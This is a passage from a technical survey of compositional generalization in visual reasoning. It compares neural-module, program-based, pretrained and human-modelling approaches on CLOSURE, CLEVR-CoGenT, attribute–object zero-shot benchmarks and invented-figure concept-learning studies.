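| compare_mat_spa | 100 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.2 | 83.3 |
| or_mat | 100 | 99.8 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 91.3 |
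| or_mat_spa | 100 | 99.5 | 89.9 | 89.5 | 88.4 |
| and_mat_spa | 100 | 51.2 | 87.8 | 40.8 | 93.0 |

Training on 36 examples with programs supplied raised NS-VQA's accuracy on and_mat_spa from 33.3% to 100%. With answers only, both program-based systems recovered on the other six tests but mostly failed on and_mat_spa. The generator gave the right program such a low probability that it never produced it and could not learn from it. MAC avoids this problem because every example adjusts its weights a little. It reached 93% on and_mat_spa but remained well below its CLEVR scores on the comparison tests.

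These repairs show how easily a system can learn a new combination once someone notices it is missing. They do not make the generator compositional, because the next untested combination could fail in the same way.

Vani and colleagues tried to make the generator more regular, using only 100 correct programs from CLEVR and none from CLOSURE. Their method, iterated learning, comes from research on how languages evolve. A generator and a set of modules first train together. A new generator then learns from the old one's programs, but only for a limited number of steps, and the cycle repeats. Each new generator learns regular patterns faster than exceptions, so the exceptions tend to disappear. With vector modules, iterated learning raised the mean score over the seven tests from about 60% to 70%. The score on compare_mat rose from 66.0% to 87.3%, but the score on and_mat_spa fell from 40.0%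 to 33.5%. Results on the logical tests varied widely between runs.

Large language models have not removed the problem either. *NeSyCoCo* (2024) reports results for LEFT, a system that runs programs with learned concepts, on three other tasks with CLEVR scenes. With correct programs, LEFT scored 100% at finding a described object, 92% on multi-step puzzles and 100% on abstract patterns. With programs written by a language model, it scored 94%, 75% and 87%. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) argues that large pretrained models now recognise objects and properties well enough, and that the open problem is choosing the symbols and the program.

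### Composition without a separate generator

Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering*, avoided the generator. Their system, Grounded Latent Trees, works out which objects each phrase of the question refers to, starting with single words and building up to longer phrases. For "red cube", it finds the objects that fit "red" and those that fit "cube" and keeps the ones in both sets. It can also merge two sets, ignore one of them, or apply a general network for relations such as "left of" and "same size as". It considers every possible way to divide the question into phrases and learns how much weight to give each from the answers alone.

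Grounded Latent Trees averaged 96.1% on CLOSURE, more than vector modules did with the correct programs. But it had the help of an object detector that Bogin and colleagues trained on 5,000 labelled CLEVR images.

Bogin and colleagues also scored one test more leniently because its questions are ambiguous. In "a cube behind the sphere that is the same colour as the cylinder", either the cube or the sphere could be the one that matches the cylinder, and CLOSURE accepts only the sphere. They allowed either reading if a system used it consistently. When they retested FiLM and MAC under this rule, the two models averaged 60.1% and 72.4%, so the ambiguity explains little of the difference.

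The system seems to generalize well because of its restrictions. It normally interprets a phrase without access to the rest of the question. When Bogin and colleagues gave it the whole question as context for every word, accuracy on CLEVR stayed at about 99%, but accuracy on CLOSURE fell from 96.1% to 87.5%. With only the general network for combining phrases, CLOSURE accuracy fell to 83.8%, and ordinary CLEVR questions would not have revealed this weakness either.

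The same restriction limits what the system can express. Bogin and colleagues give the example of "What is the most common shape?", which requires grouping the objects by shape, counting each group and choosing the largest. None of these steps corresponds to a phrase in the question, so the system cannot build the answer from the question's phrases.

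## Unseen attribute–object pairs in CLEVR-CoGenT and photographs

The test scenes in CLEVR-CoGenT, a generalization test published with CLEVR, contain combinations of colour and shape that never occur in training. The questions are of the usual kinds, unlike those in CLOSURE, which are new but concern familiar scenes. Because the objects themselves are new combinations, CLEVR-CoGenT tests recognition more directly than CURI's intrinsic split, which withholds rules about green metal objects but not the objects. Similar tests with photographs require a system to name pairs such as "wet cat" after training on other wet things and other cats.

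### Colour as a shortcut to shape

CoGenT restricts the colours of cubes and cylinders in training and swaps them for the test.

| Shape | Condition A (training) | Condition B (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | grey, blue, brown, yellow | red, green, purple, cyan |
| Cylinder | red, green, purple, cyan | grey, blue, brown, yellow |
| Sphere | all eight colours | all eight colours |

In condition A, a learner can get every shape right by recognizing spheres and using colour to tell cubes from cylinders. Any object that isn't a sphere is a cube if it is grey, blue, brown or yellow, and a cylinder if it is any other colour. In condition B, this shortcut gives the wrong shape for every cube and cylinder. A learner can't infer colour from shape as reliably, because a cube in condition A can have any of four colours.

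*Transparency by Design* (2018) measured this difference in TbD-net, a neural module network whose modules highlight regions of the image. After training on condition A, the network identified shape correctly 90% of the time for familiar combinations and 22% for swapped ones. For colour, the figures were 91% and 84%. In one image, the "cube" module missed a cyan cube and partly highlighted a brown cylinder, while the "brown" module found both that cylinder and a brown sphere.

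A mistake about shape can also cause a wrong answer about colour, since a system asked for a cube's colour has to find the cube first. In *CLEVR* (2016), one early network's accuracy on colour questions about cubes and cylinders fell from 85% in condition A to 51% in condition B, while its accuracy on spheres barely changed. *CLEVR* attributes the drop to learned biases about the objects' colours, but failing to find the right object could have contributed.

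### A correct program with the wrong symbols

NS-VQA, which runs a program on a list of recognised objects, had the lowest condition B accuracy of the systems compared in *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018). It scored 99.8% in condition A and 63.9% in condition B. Suppose a scene contains one red cube and the question is "How many cubes are there?" The program `count(cube(scene))` is correct, but it returns 0 if the scene parser has listed the object as a red cylinder. The program only has access to the list, so it cannot correct the mistake. On CLOSURE, NS-VQA produced reliable lists but wrong programs.

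Yi and colleagues confirmed that the errors came from perception by changing only the scene parser. When they gave the shape recogniser greyscale images, accuracy in condition B rose to 98.4%, without any training on condition B. Accuracy was 99.7% with a scene parser trained on ordinary CLEVR images, where every combination occurs. In both cases, the network that writes the programs had trained only on condition A.

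Retraining the original parser on 1,000 labelled images from condition B raised its accuracy there to 98.9% but lowered its accuracy in condition A to 64.9%, which suggests that the parser had learned the opposite shortcut. Retraining on images from both conditions gave at least 99% accuracy on each.

The greyscale repair worked because people knew that colour was misleading and that shape could be recognised without it. Wüst and colleagues used similar knowledge when they removed colour from Pix2Code's language. A biased object extractor would presumably cause errors in Pix2Code, just as the biased parser did in NS-VQA.

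The table also includes results from *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018), whose network follows the grammatical structure of the question, and from *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA* (2026), which introduces a transformer called DEAL. MDETR, ViLT and LXMERT are transformers pretrained on images and text. All systems were trained only on condition A, and the scores are percentages.

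| System | Type | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NS-VQA | program run on a list of objects | 99.8 | 63.9 |
| TbD-net | neural modules | 98.8 | 75.4 |
| LEFT | program with learned concepts | 99.5 | 76.2 |
| MDETR | pretrained transformer | 99.8 | 76.7 |
| FiLM | network without a program | 98.3 | 78.8 |
| NeSyCoCo | program with learned concepts | 99.6 | 78.8 |
| Transformer modules | neural modules | 98.0 | 80.1 |
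| ViLT | pretrained transformer | 98.2 | 83.3 |
| Dependency-tree network | network arranged by grammar | 97.4 | 83.5 |
| LXMERT | pretrained transformer | 99.1 | 86.7 |
| DEAL | transformer trained on mixed features | 99.2 | 88.2 |
| NS-VQA, shape from greyscale | program run on a list of objects | 99.6 | 98.4 |

Programs and modules gave no general advantage here. Pretraining alone was not enough either, since MDETR scored below FiLM despite training on 1.3 million image-text pairs. DEAL scored highest among the systems that did not have colour removed by hand. During part of its training, it replaces some features of one example with those of another, creating combinations that the training scenes lack. Without this and a second technique for keeping features independent, DEAL still scored 84.3%. Its pretrained object detector and word codes may partly explain this score.

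Dividing an image into objects does not necessarily solve the problem either. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) compared ordinary features from pretrained image networks with versions grouped by object. On held-out combinations in CLEVRTex, a set of scenes with textured objects, a model using ordinary SigLIP2 features scored 88.0% when trained on the easiest training set and 58.4% when trained on the hardest. With features grouped by object, it scored 86.9% and 59.3%. The training set affected the scores far more than the grouping did.

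### Combining scores instead of fixed symbols

NS-VQA's list records one shape for each object and no measure of uncertainty. *NeSyCoCo* describes a system that instead scores how well each concept fits each object. A large language model writes the program, and a neural network calculates the scores from the object's features and a numerical code for the concept's name. The program then combines the scores.

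NeSyCoCo modifies LEFT, whose concept scores have no fixed range. For "red and rubber", LEFT takes the smaller of the two concepts' scores, so a concept whose scores are generally low can dominate the result. NeSyCoCo converts each score to a number between 0 and 1, then multiplies the two.

| Object | Score for "red" | Score for "rubber" | LEFT's combined score | NeSyCoCo's combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
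| First | 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9997 × 0.731 = 0.73 |
| Second | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.881 × 0.769 = 0.68 |

LEFT takes the minimum of the two scores, so it ranks the second object higher, although the first scores much higher for "red" and nearly the same for "rubber". NeSyCoCo multiplies the scores and ranks the first higher. Multiplying also means that an error during training adjusts both concepts, whereas taking the minimum adjusts only the one with the lower score.

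On CoGenT, NeSyCoCo scored 78.8% in condition B, 2.6 points above LEFT and level with FiLM. Combining scores in a better way can improve accuracy only a little if the score for "cube" is already wrong when the cube is red.

The benefit was larger on ReaSCAN, where the difficulty lies more in the language. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) created this benchmark after finding that its predecessor, gSCAN, did not require compositional interpretation. An agent in a two-dimensional world receives commands that identify an object by its properties and its relations to other objects. The experiments in *NeSyCoCo* compared NeSyCoCo with LEFT and a transformer guided by the grammar of the command, and tested only whether each system found the right object.

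| New in the test | Grammar-guided transformer | LEFT | NeSyCoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yellow square", by colour and shape | 99.6 | 97.8 | 99.1 |
| Red square, anywhere in the command | 97.3 | 80.3 | 94.1 |
| "Small cylinder", by size and shape | 99.6 | 95.5 | 98.5 |
| Small red circle together with large blue square | 95.4 | 93.0 | 98.9 |
| "Same size as" together with "inside of" | 90.1 | 95.8 | 98.7 |
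| Three relative clauses | 92.5 | 92.2 | 96.8 |
| Two relative clauses with "that is" instead of "and" | 21.7 | 91.5 | 95.9 |
| Mean | 85.2 | 92.3 | 97.5 |

Most of the programs' advantage over the transformer comes from the last kind of command. If that kind is excluded, the transformer averages 95.8%, above LEFT's 92.4% and close to NeSyCoCo's 97.7%.

NeSyCoCo's new way of combining scores accounts for about four of the five points by which it beats LEFT. In ablations, removing the word codes lowered NeSyCoCo's average from 97.5% to 96.5%. Returning to LEFT's method of combining scores as well lowered it to 92.5%, and also removing the grammatical information from the language model's prompt lowered it to 92.3%, the same as LEFT.

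Many of NeSyCoCo's remaining errors involve size. In ReaSCAN, whether an object counts as small depends on the other objects, but NeSyCoCo predicts each object's size without comparing it to the others.

### Naming pairs in photographs

In compositional zero-shot learning, a system names the attribute and the object in a photograph, even when no training image showed that pair. For example, it might have to recognise a wet cat after training on wet dogs, cute dogs and cute cats. Three datasets are standard for testing this ability.

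| | MIT-States | UT-Zappos | C-GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | objects in different states | shoes of different materials | everyday scenes |
| Attributes | 115 | 16 | 413 |
| Objects | 245 | 12 | 674 |
| Pairs in training | 1,262 | 83 | 5,592 |
| Unseen pairs in the test | 400 | 18 | 923 |
| Closed-world candidates | 1,662 | 101 | 6,515 |
| Open-world candidates | 28,175 | 192 | 278,362 |

In closed-world scoring, the system chooses from the training pairs and the unseen test pairs, so people have already excluded most implausible combinations. In open-world scoring, the candidates are every possible attribute–object pair, although some systems first filter out pairs they classify as implausible. Older papers sometimes use "closed-world" for an easier test in which only the unseen pairs are candidates.

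A network trained only on the seen pairs tends to give them higher scores. Purushwalkam, Nickel and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Driven Modular Networks for Zero-Shot Compositional Learning*, therefore adopted a measure from other research on unseen categories. It adds the same number, or bias, to the score of every unseen pair. With a very low bias the system names only seen pairs, and with a very high one it names only unseen pairs. Plotting accuracy on seen pairs against accuracy on unseen pairs for every bias gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) is the main score. Many papers also report the highest harmonic mean along the curve:

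harmonic mean = 2 × seen × unseen / (seen + unseen)

The AUC is usually low because it cannot exceed the product of the best seen accuracy and the best unseen accuracy. On MIT-States, Purushwalkam and colleagues' system reached 20.2% on seen pairs and 20.1% on unseen ones, which limits its AUC to 4.1%. Its actual AUC was 2.9%.

The labels themselves limit what scores on MIT-States can show. *TOMCAT* (2025), citing earlier work, puts the share of incorrect labels at about 70%.

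### Modules that change with the pair

Purushwalkam and colleagues built one of the early modular systems for this task. An image network, pretrained on ordinary object recognition and then left unchanged, turns the photograph into a list of features. These pass through up to three layers of 24 small modules. A separate gating network takes a candidate pair, such as "wet" and "cat", and sets the strength of every connection between modules:

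input to module j = Σₖ g(k → j) × output of module k

The strengths *g* of the connections into a module add up to 1. The last layer produces a single score for how well the photograph fits the pair. The system scores every candidate pair this way and chooses the one with the highest score.

The modules have no assigned functions, unlike the "purple" and "same_size" modules tested on CLOSURE. For a new pair, the system reuses its modules with different connection strengths. It had the highest AUC of the four methods compared, with 2.9% on MIT-States (next best 2.4%) and 29.3% on UT-Zappos (next best 27.1%).

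Ablations on the validation images show that changing the connections was only part of the reason.

| Version | AUC, MIT-States | AUC, UT-Zappos |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 3.5 | 36.8 |
| Same connections for every pair, with the pair as an extra input | 3.2 | 32.7 |
| Same connections for every pair, with the pair added only at the end | 0.8 | 20.1 |

Giving every pair the same connections lowered the scores by 0.3 and 4.1 points. Processing the photograph without reference to the pair lowered them by a further 2.4 and 12.6 points. Letting the candidate pair influence how the network analyses the image therefore helped more than giving each pair its own connections, and a network can do this without separate modules.

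### Pretraining and the best recent scores

The leading recent systems start from CLIP, a network that learned from captioned images to give matching pictures and texts similar codes. CLIP can name pairs without training on these benchmarks, by comparing a photograph with phrases such as "a photo of a wet cat". CSP, a 2023 method, improves on this by learning new codes for the attribute and object words. The table gives closed-world AUC, mostly from comparisons in *Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (Liu, Li and Niu, 2026) and *PRISM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

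| System | MIT-States | UT-Zappos | C-GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-driven modular network, 2019 | 2.9 | 29.3 | – |
| CLIP without further training | 11.0 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| CSP, 2023 | 19.4 | 33.0 | 6.2 |
| TOMCAT, 2025 | 22.6 | 48.3 | 16.0 |
| Shift by Analogy, 2026 | 24.3 | 45.5 | 17.3 |
| PRISM, 2026 | 23.3 | 53.7 | 16.7 |

On MIT-States, pretraining explains more of the progress than modular structure does. CLIP scored almost four times as high as the modular network before seeing any of the benchmark's training images, and CSP reached 19.4% by learning new word embeddings. Later methods have added another five points. The modular network, from 2019, used a much smaller image network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modularity. On UT-Zappos, CLIP alone did far worse than the modular network, so telling shoe materials apart depended heavily on training with the benchmark's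 images.

Pretraining also makes it uncertain whether the withheld pairs are unseen. The benchmark's training set contains no images of them, but CLIP may have learned from captioned photographs of some. Its success on those pairs could then reflect memory as well as recombination.

The best recent systems score the attribute, the object and the whole pair separately and add the results, so they do reuse parts. However, the components that Liu and colleagues tested individually made little difference. On MIT-States, no single change lowered the AUC by more than 0.4 points, which was the drop from removing the training for separate attribute and object recognition. Their system also has small trainable layers inside CLIP's networks, but they do not report a score with only those layers.

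PRISM leads on UT-Zappos for a different reason. It keeps adjusting itself on the unlabelled test images and shares each correction among all pairs with the same attribute or object. It was 11 points more accurate than Shift by Analogy on seen pairs, but its best accuracy on unseen pairs was lower, at 73.8% against 77.8%, so its higher AUC is not evidence that it is better at recombining attributes and objects.

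Small differences between systems mean little, because the same system can score very differently in different papers. FlowComposer, another system from 2026, has an AUC of 46.8% on UT-Zappos in the comparison by Wang and colleagues but 36.7% in a reproduction by Liu and colleagues.

Under open-world scoring, which removes the closed-world list, Shift by Analogy's best accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 55.4% to 20.7% on MIT-States and from 42.8% to 11.0% on C-GQA, while its best accuracy on seen pairs stayed the same. Some of the extra errors may be reasonable descriptions. Even in closed-world scoring, a comparison network's answer "wet basement" was counted as wrong because the label was "damp basement".

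### Attributes that look different on different objects

A wet cat has dark, clumped fur, while a wet street is shiny and reflects lights. A detector for "wet" trained only on streets might rely on reflections and miss the cat. In CoGenT, a cube's colour barely affects how its shape looks, so the ideal learner represents shape and colour separately. To recognise "wet", however, a learner needs to take the object into account.

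Purushwalkam and colleagues make the same point about "wrinkled", which looks very different on an envelope than on a dog, and varies even between two dogs. Their gating network partly adjusted to this. It selected similar connections for a large table and a small table, but very different ones for rusty water and rusty wire. The connections it reused depended on how alike two pairs looked as well as on the words they shared.

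Shift by Analogy tries to construct the appearance of an unseen pair from three seen ones:

sliced bread = sliced tomato − fresh tomato + fresh bread

This is the same calculation that Uselis and colleagues used for the blue circle. Here, each term is the difference between CLIP's code for a pair's name and the average code of its photographs. Liu and colleagues divide each such difference *r* into an effect of the attribute *a*, an effect of the object *o*, and an interaction between them:

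r(a, o) = attribute effect(a) + object effect(o) + interaction(a, o)

In the calculation for sliced bread, the effects of "tomato" and "fresh" cancel, leaving those of "sliced" and "bread". But the result contains the interactions for sliced tomato, fresh tomato and fresh bread instead of the one for sliced bread. The analogy is exact only if these four interactions happen to balance, as they would if attributes looked the same on every object.

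Over the 400 unseen pairs in MIT-States, the constructed codes had an average similarity of 0.54 to the centre of a pair's photographs, compared with 0.29 for the names alone, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. But a simpler estimate, based only on other states of the same object, such as fresh and burnt bread, reached 0.55. Replacing the measured differences with zeros and retraining left the AUC almost unchanged, so the analogy contributed little to the system's accuracy.

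Other evidence suggests that it helps to take the object into account when recognising its attribute. *A Conditional Probability Framework for Compositional Zero-shot Learning* (2025) compared ways to guide the part of a system that recognises attributes. On C-GQA, the closed-world AUC was 7.6% with guidance from the attribute's name, 7.7% with guidance from the object's name, and 8.2% with guidance from the object's appearance in the photograph.

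## People and program models learning invented figures

Fodor and Pylyshyn based their argument on what minds can do with familiar parts. Zhou and Lake (2021), in *Flexible Compositional Learning of Structured Visual Concepts*, measured this ability in people, using figures nobody had seen before. Zhou, Feinman and Lake (2024), in *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*, reanalysed people's answers from that study and added a task in which people built their own figures. Both studies compared people with a model that represents each concept as a program.

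### The figures and the two tasks

Participants played the assistant of a professor who collects "alien figures" on a new planet. In each trial, they saw four odd shapes and were told that every figure in the trial consisted only of these. A figure has one to three shapes, which join along sides of equal length without overlapping. Participants then saw a few figures that shared a name. These were all positive examples, so several rules usually fitted them. CURI also supplies negative examples.

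The rules combine parts in different ways. In the table, *p1* and *p2* are particular shapes, and *x* is a variable that can stand for any of the four shapes.

| Rule | Everyday parallel | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Two given shapes in one fixed arrangement | a bicycle | `attach*(p1, p2, 0)` |
| Two given shapes in any arrangement | – | `attach(p1, p2)` |
| Any figure that contains a given shape | vehicles, if all have a wheel | `has(p1)` |
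| Any two identical shapes | a pair of gloves | `map (x → attach(x, x))` |
| A fixed pair plus any third shape | – | `map (x → attach(attach*(p1, p1, 0), x))` |

In the classification task, participants saw one to six examples per trial and decided whether each of 9 to 13 new figures had the same name. Zhou and Lake recruited 100 people online and analysed data from the 77 who passed every attention check. Of these, 32 did a simpler set of 11 trials and 45 did a more complex set of 10.

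In the generation task, participants assembled a new figure for the name. Of 135 people, 5 failed a quiz about the drawing tool and 42 only copied the examples. Zhou and colleagues analysed the other 88, so their results describe people who chose to make something new.

### Averaging over programs

The model, called Bayesian program induction, weighs every rule by two quantities, the first of which is its prior probability. A grammar builds each program through a series of choices, such as whether to use a variable and which shape to name, and the prior is the product of the probabilities of those choices. Longer programs involve more choices, so they usually have lower priors.

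The second quantity is the likelihood. If a rule *h* allows |h| different figures, including all *k* examples in the set *X*, then

P(X | h) = (1 / |h|)ᵏ

and if it excludes any of them, the likelihood is zero. A narrow rule therefore gains on a broad one with every example that fits both. To judge a new figure, the model adds up the probabilities of the rules that allow it, as CURI's oracles do. Because the grammar allows infinitely many programs, Zhou and colleagues used 5,254 that a random search had found to fit at least one set of examples well. The model has no learned library, and people wrote all its functions.

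In one trial, the three examples are a joined pair of shape 1, a joined pair of shape 2 and a joined pair of shape 3. "Any two identical shapes" fits, but so does "any two identical shapes except shape 4". Zhou, Feinman and Lake (2023) give the full grammar in their preprint, with the probabilities that best fitted people's classifications. Excluding shape 4 takes three extra choices in the grammar, with probabilities of 0.999, 1/2 and 1/4, so before any examples are seen, the narrower rule is about an eighth as probable as the broader one.

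Suppose each shape can join its twin in the same number of ways. The narrower rule then allows three quarters as many figures, which makes each example 4/3 times as probable. After three examples its relative weight is

1/8 × (4/3)³ ≈ 0.30

against 1 for the broader rule. If these were the only two rules, the broader one would have a probability of 1 / 1.30, or 77%. (This leaves out the settings that soften the prior and the likelihood and allow for random answers.)

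| New figure | Any identical pair | Identical pair, not shape 4 | Model's probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of shape 1, rearranged | yes | yes | 100% |
| Two copies of shape 4 | yes | no | 77% |
| Shape 1 joined to shape 2 | no | no | 0% |

The model can accept the pair of shape 4s, which does not appear in the examples, because *x* can stand for any shape. Its confidence would fall to 59% after six examples if shape 4 were still missing from them.

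### The match with people's judgements

Zhou and colleagues correlated each model's probability of "yes" with the share of participants who answered "yes", and averaged the correlations over trials. They compared the full model with two reduced versions and with two baselines without rules, which accept a new figure if it resembles the examples. One baseline compares image features from ResNet-50, a network pretrained on photographs. The other compares written codes that list a figure's shapes, arrangement and orientation.

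| Model | Input | Mean correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Full program model | symbols | 0.901 |
| Without variables | symbols | 0.835 |
| Without rules about defining shapes | symbols | 0.810 |
| Similarity of written codes | symbols | 0.813 |
| Similarity of image features | images | 0.577 |

Replacing images with written codes closes nearly three quarters of the gap between the image baseline and the program model. As in the Pix2Code experiments, much of the apparent advantage of programs comes from being given an accurate description of the scene. ResNet-50 was also not trained on these figures, so its score is weak evidence of what a network could learn.

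The remaining gap is better evidence for the program language. The written-code baseline had trouble with rules that extend to unseen shapes, such as the identical pairs. Each reduced program model lost most of its accuracy in predicting people's responses on the trials that needed the ability it lacked.

The 2021 version makes it unlikely that part of the full model's fit comes from the flexibility of its 12 adjustable numbers. That version had only four, which Zhou and Lake set using just the simpler trials. The correlation was 0.952 on those trials and about 0.95 on the more complex ones, which included kinds of rule not used in the fitting.

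The fitted numbers also describe people's assumptions, with a probability of 0.999 that a concept includes every rotation of a figure. Participants accepted rotated copies even after seeing several examples all in the same orientation, and they readily accepted new arrangements of the same shapes.

### Completed sets and rearranged parts

The program model was less successful at predicting what people would build. After seeing pairs of shapes 1, 2 and 3, participants strongly preferred to make a pair of shape 4s. Under the rule "any two identical shapes", the model gives that pair no higher probability than the others, because it assumes that each example is drawn independently from the figures the rule allows.

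Zhou and colleagues found the same habit when three examples showed three of the four possible orientations. Across all trials with one item missing, participants completed the set 59% of the time. Another 14% of the time, they rearranged parts from the examples into a more complex figure, to which the model often assigned a much lower probability.

When classifying figures, participants showed the opposite tendency and were slightly less willing to accept a figure that completed a set than one made of shapes they had already seen. Zhou and colleagues suggest, without testing either explanation, that people who build a figure may be looking for an especially good example or for the one they think the experimenter wants.

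The researchers then built a generative neuro-symbolic model, or GNS, which keeps the outline of a program but uses neural networks to make the choices. One network summarises the example images. Others select an orientation, a first shape, the next shape and the sides where it attaches, and determine when to stop. After each step, ordinary code draws the unfinished figure, which the networks use in making the next choice.

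People supplied only 155 sets of answers, five for each of 31 kinds of trial. That is too few to train these networks, so Zhou and colleagues added artificial data. They kept one set of each kind out of training, and the table shows how well each version predicted the figures people made in those sets. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Model and training data | Mean log-likelihood per figure |
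|---|---|
| Program model | −4.741 |
| GNS, random concepts from the program model | −4.930 |
| + the program model's answers to the real trials | −4.645 |
| + people's answers | −4.535 |
| + artificial examples of completing and rearranging | −4.444 |

The full GNS gave the figures people made a geometric mean probability about 35% higher than the program model did. It outperformed the program model even before training on any human answers, so the networks did more than memorise what people had built.

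The GNS's success with completed sets is weaker evidence because a third of its training episodes were artificially designed to teach completing and rearranging, at the 59% and 14% rates observed in people. The result shows that the networks can represent these habits, but not that they would have learned them without those episodes. Zhou and colleagues call this part a proof of concept. The test also used new sets of shapes in familiar kinds of trial, so it didn't measure how the GNS handles an unfamiliar kind of rule.

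### Agreement with people is not accuracy

A model's probabilities can correlate closely with people's judgments even when its answers are wrong. Suppose 55%, 70% and 85% of participants accept three figures that belong to a concept, and a model gives those figures probabilities of 15%, 30% and 45%. The correlation is perfect, but with a threshold of 50% the model would reject all three.

Many of the trials have no single correct answer because several rules fit the examples. When every example had the same arrangement and people accepted other arrangements, a model scored higher by accepting them too. If the intended rule had required the arrangement in the examples, both the people and the model would have been wrong.

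The program model also had "attach", variables and all four shapes from the start, so there was no training set from which to withhold combinations. Its correlation of 0.901 therefore can't be compared with a score on one of CURI's held-out splits. The experiments can show which abilities a model needs to generalize as people do, and the results from the reduced versions suggest that using variables is one of them.

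In *Few-Shot Learning of Visual Compositional Concepts through Probabilistic Schema Induction*, Lee, Webb and colleagues (2025) found that the most accurate version of a model can be among the least humanlike. They tested a model that does not use programs on the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of 23 problems about relations between irregular shapes, such as whether a small shape lies inside a large one. The version that compared only relations was the most accurate on problems that depend on a single relation between two objects. But its learning curve differed from people's by at least 11.4 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for a version that also used the objects' appearance.

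### Are programs needed, or only structured parts?

Probabilistic Schema Induction (PSI), the model in that study, represents each image as a graph whose nodes are objects and whose connections record seven relations, including "inside", "touching" and "same shape". PSI matches objects that play the same role in different examples, then averages the matched graphs into a schema. For example, if two images each show a small shape inside a large one, but in different places on the page, PSI pairs small with small and large with large. It builds one schema from the positive examples and one from the negative examples, then gives a new image the label of the more similar schema.

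PSI is similar to the prototypical network tested on CURI, except that it averages matched objects and relations instead of one list of numbers per scene. The matching helped on the single-relation problems, where a baseline with one list per image was less accurate than PSI and differed from the human learning curve by 8.1 points. A version that matched patches of the image, with no explicit relations, differed from the human curve by 6.7 points.

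Structured parts without programs were therefore enough to come close to people on simple relations. However, Lee and colleagues took the objects and relations directly from the software that drew the images, so PSI did not have to recognise them. PSI also failed to match people on problems that compare one relation with another, such as whether two small shapes are equally far from a large one. Its graphs cannot represent such comparisons, whereas a program can by nesting one function inside another. Lee and colleagues suggest adding another level to the graph, which would give PSI some of this ability.

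*Learning to Infer Generative Template Programs for Visual Concepts* (Jones, Chaudhuri and Ritchie, 2024) introduced Template Programs, a method that infers programs from images. Given five images of a concept, one network produces a partial program that all five images share. Other networks fill its gaps and set the remaining numbers separately for each image. For a group of chairs with solid backs and armrests but two kinds of base, the shared program specifies the back and armrests and leaves a gap for the base. Filling the gap in new ways produces new chairs.

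Jones and colleagues tested this on drawings made of coloured circles, squares and triangles. Some test concepts combined familiar attributes in new ways, some had a new attribute, and some were of a new type, such as a bookshelf. A neural network without programs produced reasonable drawings for a new combination, a chair seen from the side, but its drawings became nonsensical as the concepts became less familiar. Template Programs also got worse, but less so. Their advantage was clearer on new attributes and new types of concept than on new combinations of familiar attributes. Jones and colleagues show this with sample drawings and don't give scores for each kind of concept.

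In their ablations, removing the gaps worsened results by at most 4% on any measure, while removing the ability to fix a value for the whole group, or to reuse one value in several places, worsened them by up to 21%. Reusing a value works much like repeating *x* in "any two identical shapes", which the program model of human judgements also needed.

A network may be able to learn this kind of reuse from practice. In *Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines*, Zhou, Lake and Williams (2024) taught 117 people simple changes to cartoon cars, such as adding a window or painting it, then asked them for the result of two changes in a row, a combination they had not seen. Order mattered, because painting a window does nothing if the car doesn't have one yet. Unlike most of the alien-figure trials, each question had a correct answer, and people gave it 86.8% of the time.

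A standard transformer with no built-in symbolic operations came close to that accuracy. However, it had been trained on many other pairs of changes, and it received the cars as written descriptions, so the result concerns recombination and not vision. Current vision-language models can also do well on a related task with images as input. In *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026), the best model reached a class-balanced accuracy of 90.4% when given the kinds of attribute to consider.

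## Networks without built-in modules: the effect of training coverage and scale

An ordinary neural network starts with no library of functions and no modules assigned to particular jobs, so it can reuse only the parts it learns in training. Early tests suggested that such networks learn few reusable parts. Later studies varied the training data and found that the number of different combinations matters more than the number of images.

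### Longer chains and swapped parts

*A Study of Compositional Generalization in Neural Models* (Klinger, Adjodah and colleagues, 2020) introduced ConceptWorld, a logical language for visual concepts with a program that draws matching images. Its basic concepts describe points on a grid, such as "x is red" or "y is one point east of x". Larger concepts combine smaller ones. For example, four adjacent points make a square, and squares joined by "east of" make a row.

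The researchers trained five kinds of small network. Three were ordinary designs: a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a shortened ResNet, which is a deeper convolutional network. The other two, WReN and PrediNet, were designed to pick out relations. WReN contains a relation network like the one tested on CURI.

The first test measured productivity. The networks trained on rows of one or two squares, then classified longer rows as all red, all blue or mixed. The table gives F1 scores for mixed rows. F1 combines the share of "mixed" answers that are correct with the share of mixed rows that the network labels correctly, and a perfect score is 1.

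| Network | 3 squares | 5 squares | 7 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, pretrained on photographs | 0.990 | 0.827 | 0.646 |
| ResNet | 0.981 | 0.742 | 0.512 |
| WReN | 0.828 | 0.499 | 0.350 |
| Convolutional network | 0.929 | 0.304 | 0.050 |
| PrediNet | 0.705 | 0.321 | 0.195 |
| Fully connected network | 0.119 | 0 | 0 |

Scores for the single-colour rows were higher but can be misleading. The fully connected network scored 0.80 on both red and blue rows of five and seven squares. A network gets exactly this score if it labels every single-colour row correctly but labels half the mixed rows red and the other half blue.

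In a harder test, the network had to distinguish chains of coloured locks and keys that lead to a gem from chains that break off. On chains of five, WReN scored 0.642 for complete chains and 0.154 for broken ones. A network that called every chain complete would score 0.667 and 0, so WReN had learned little about what makes a chain complete.

The last test replaced pieces with others of the same type. "Type 1" covered red squares and F-shaped pieces, and "type 2" covered blue squares and Z-shaped pieces. The networks trained on single pieces of every kind, but only on pairs of squares. No network scored above 0.36 on any kind of pair when the test replaced one square with the other piece of its type, or above 0.10 when it replaced both.

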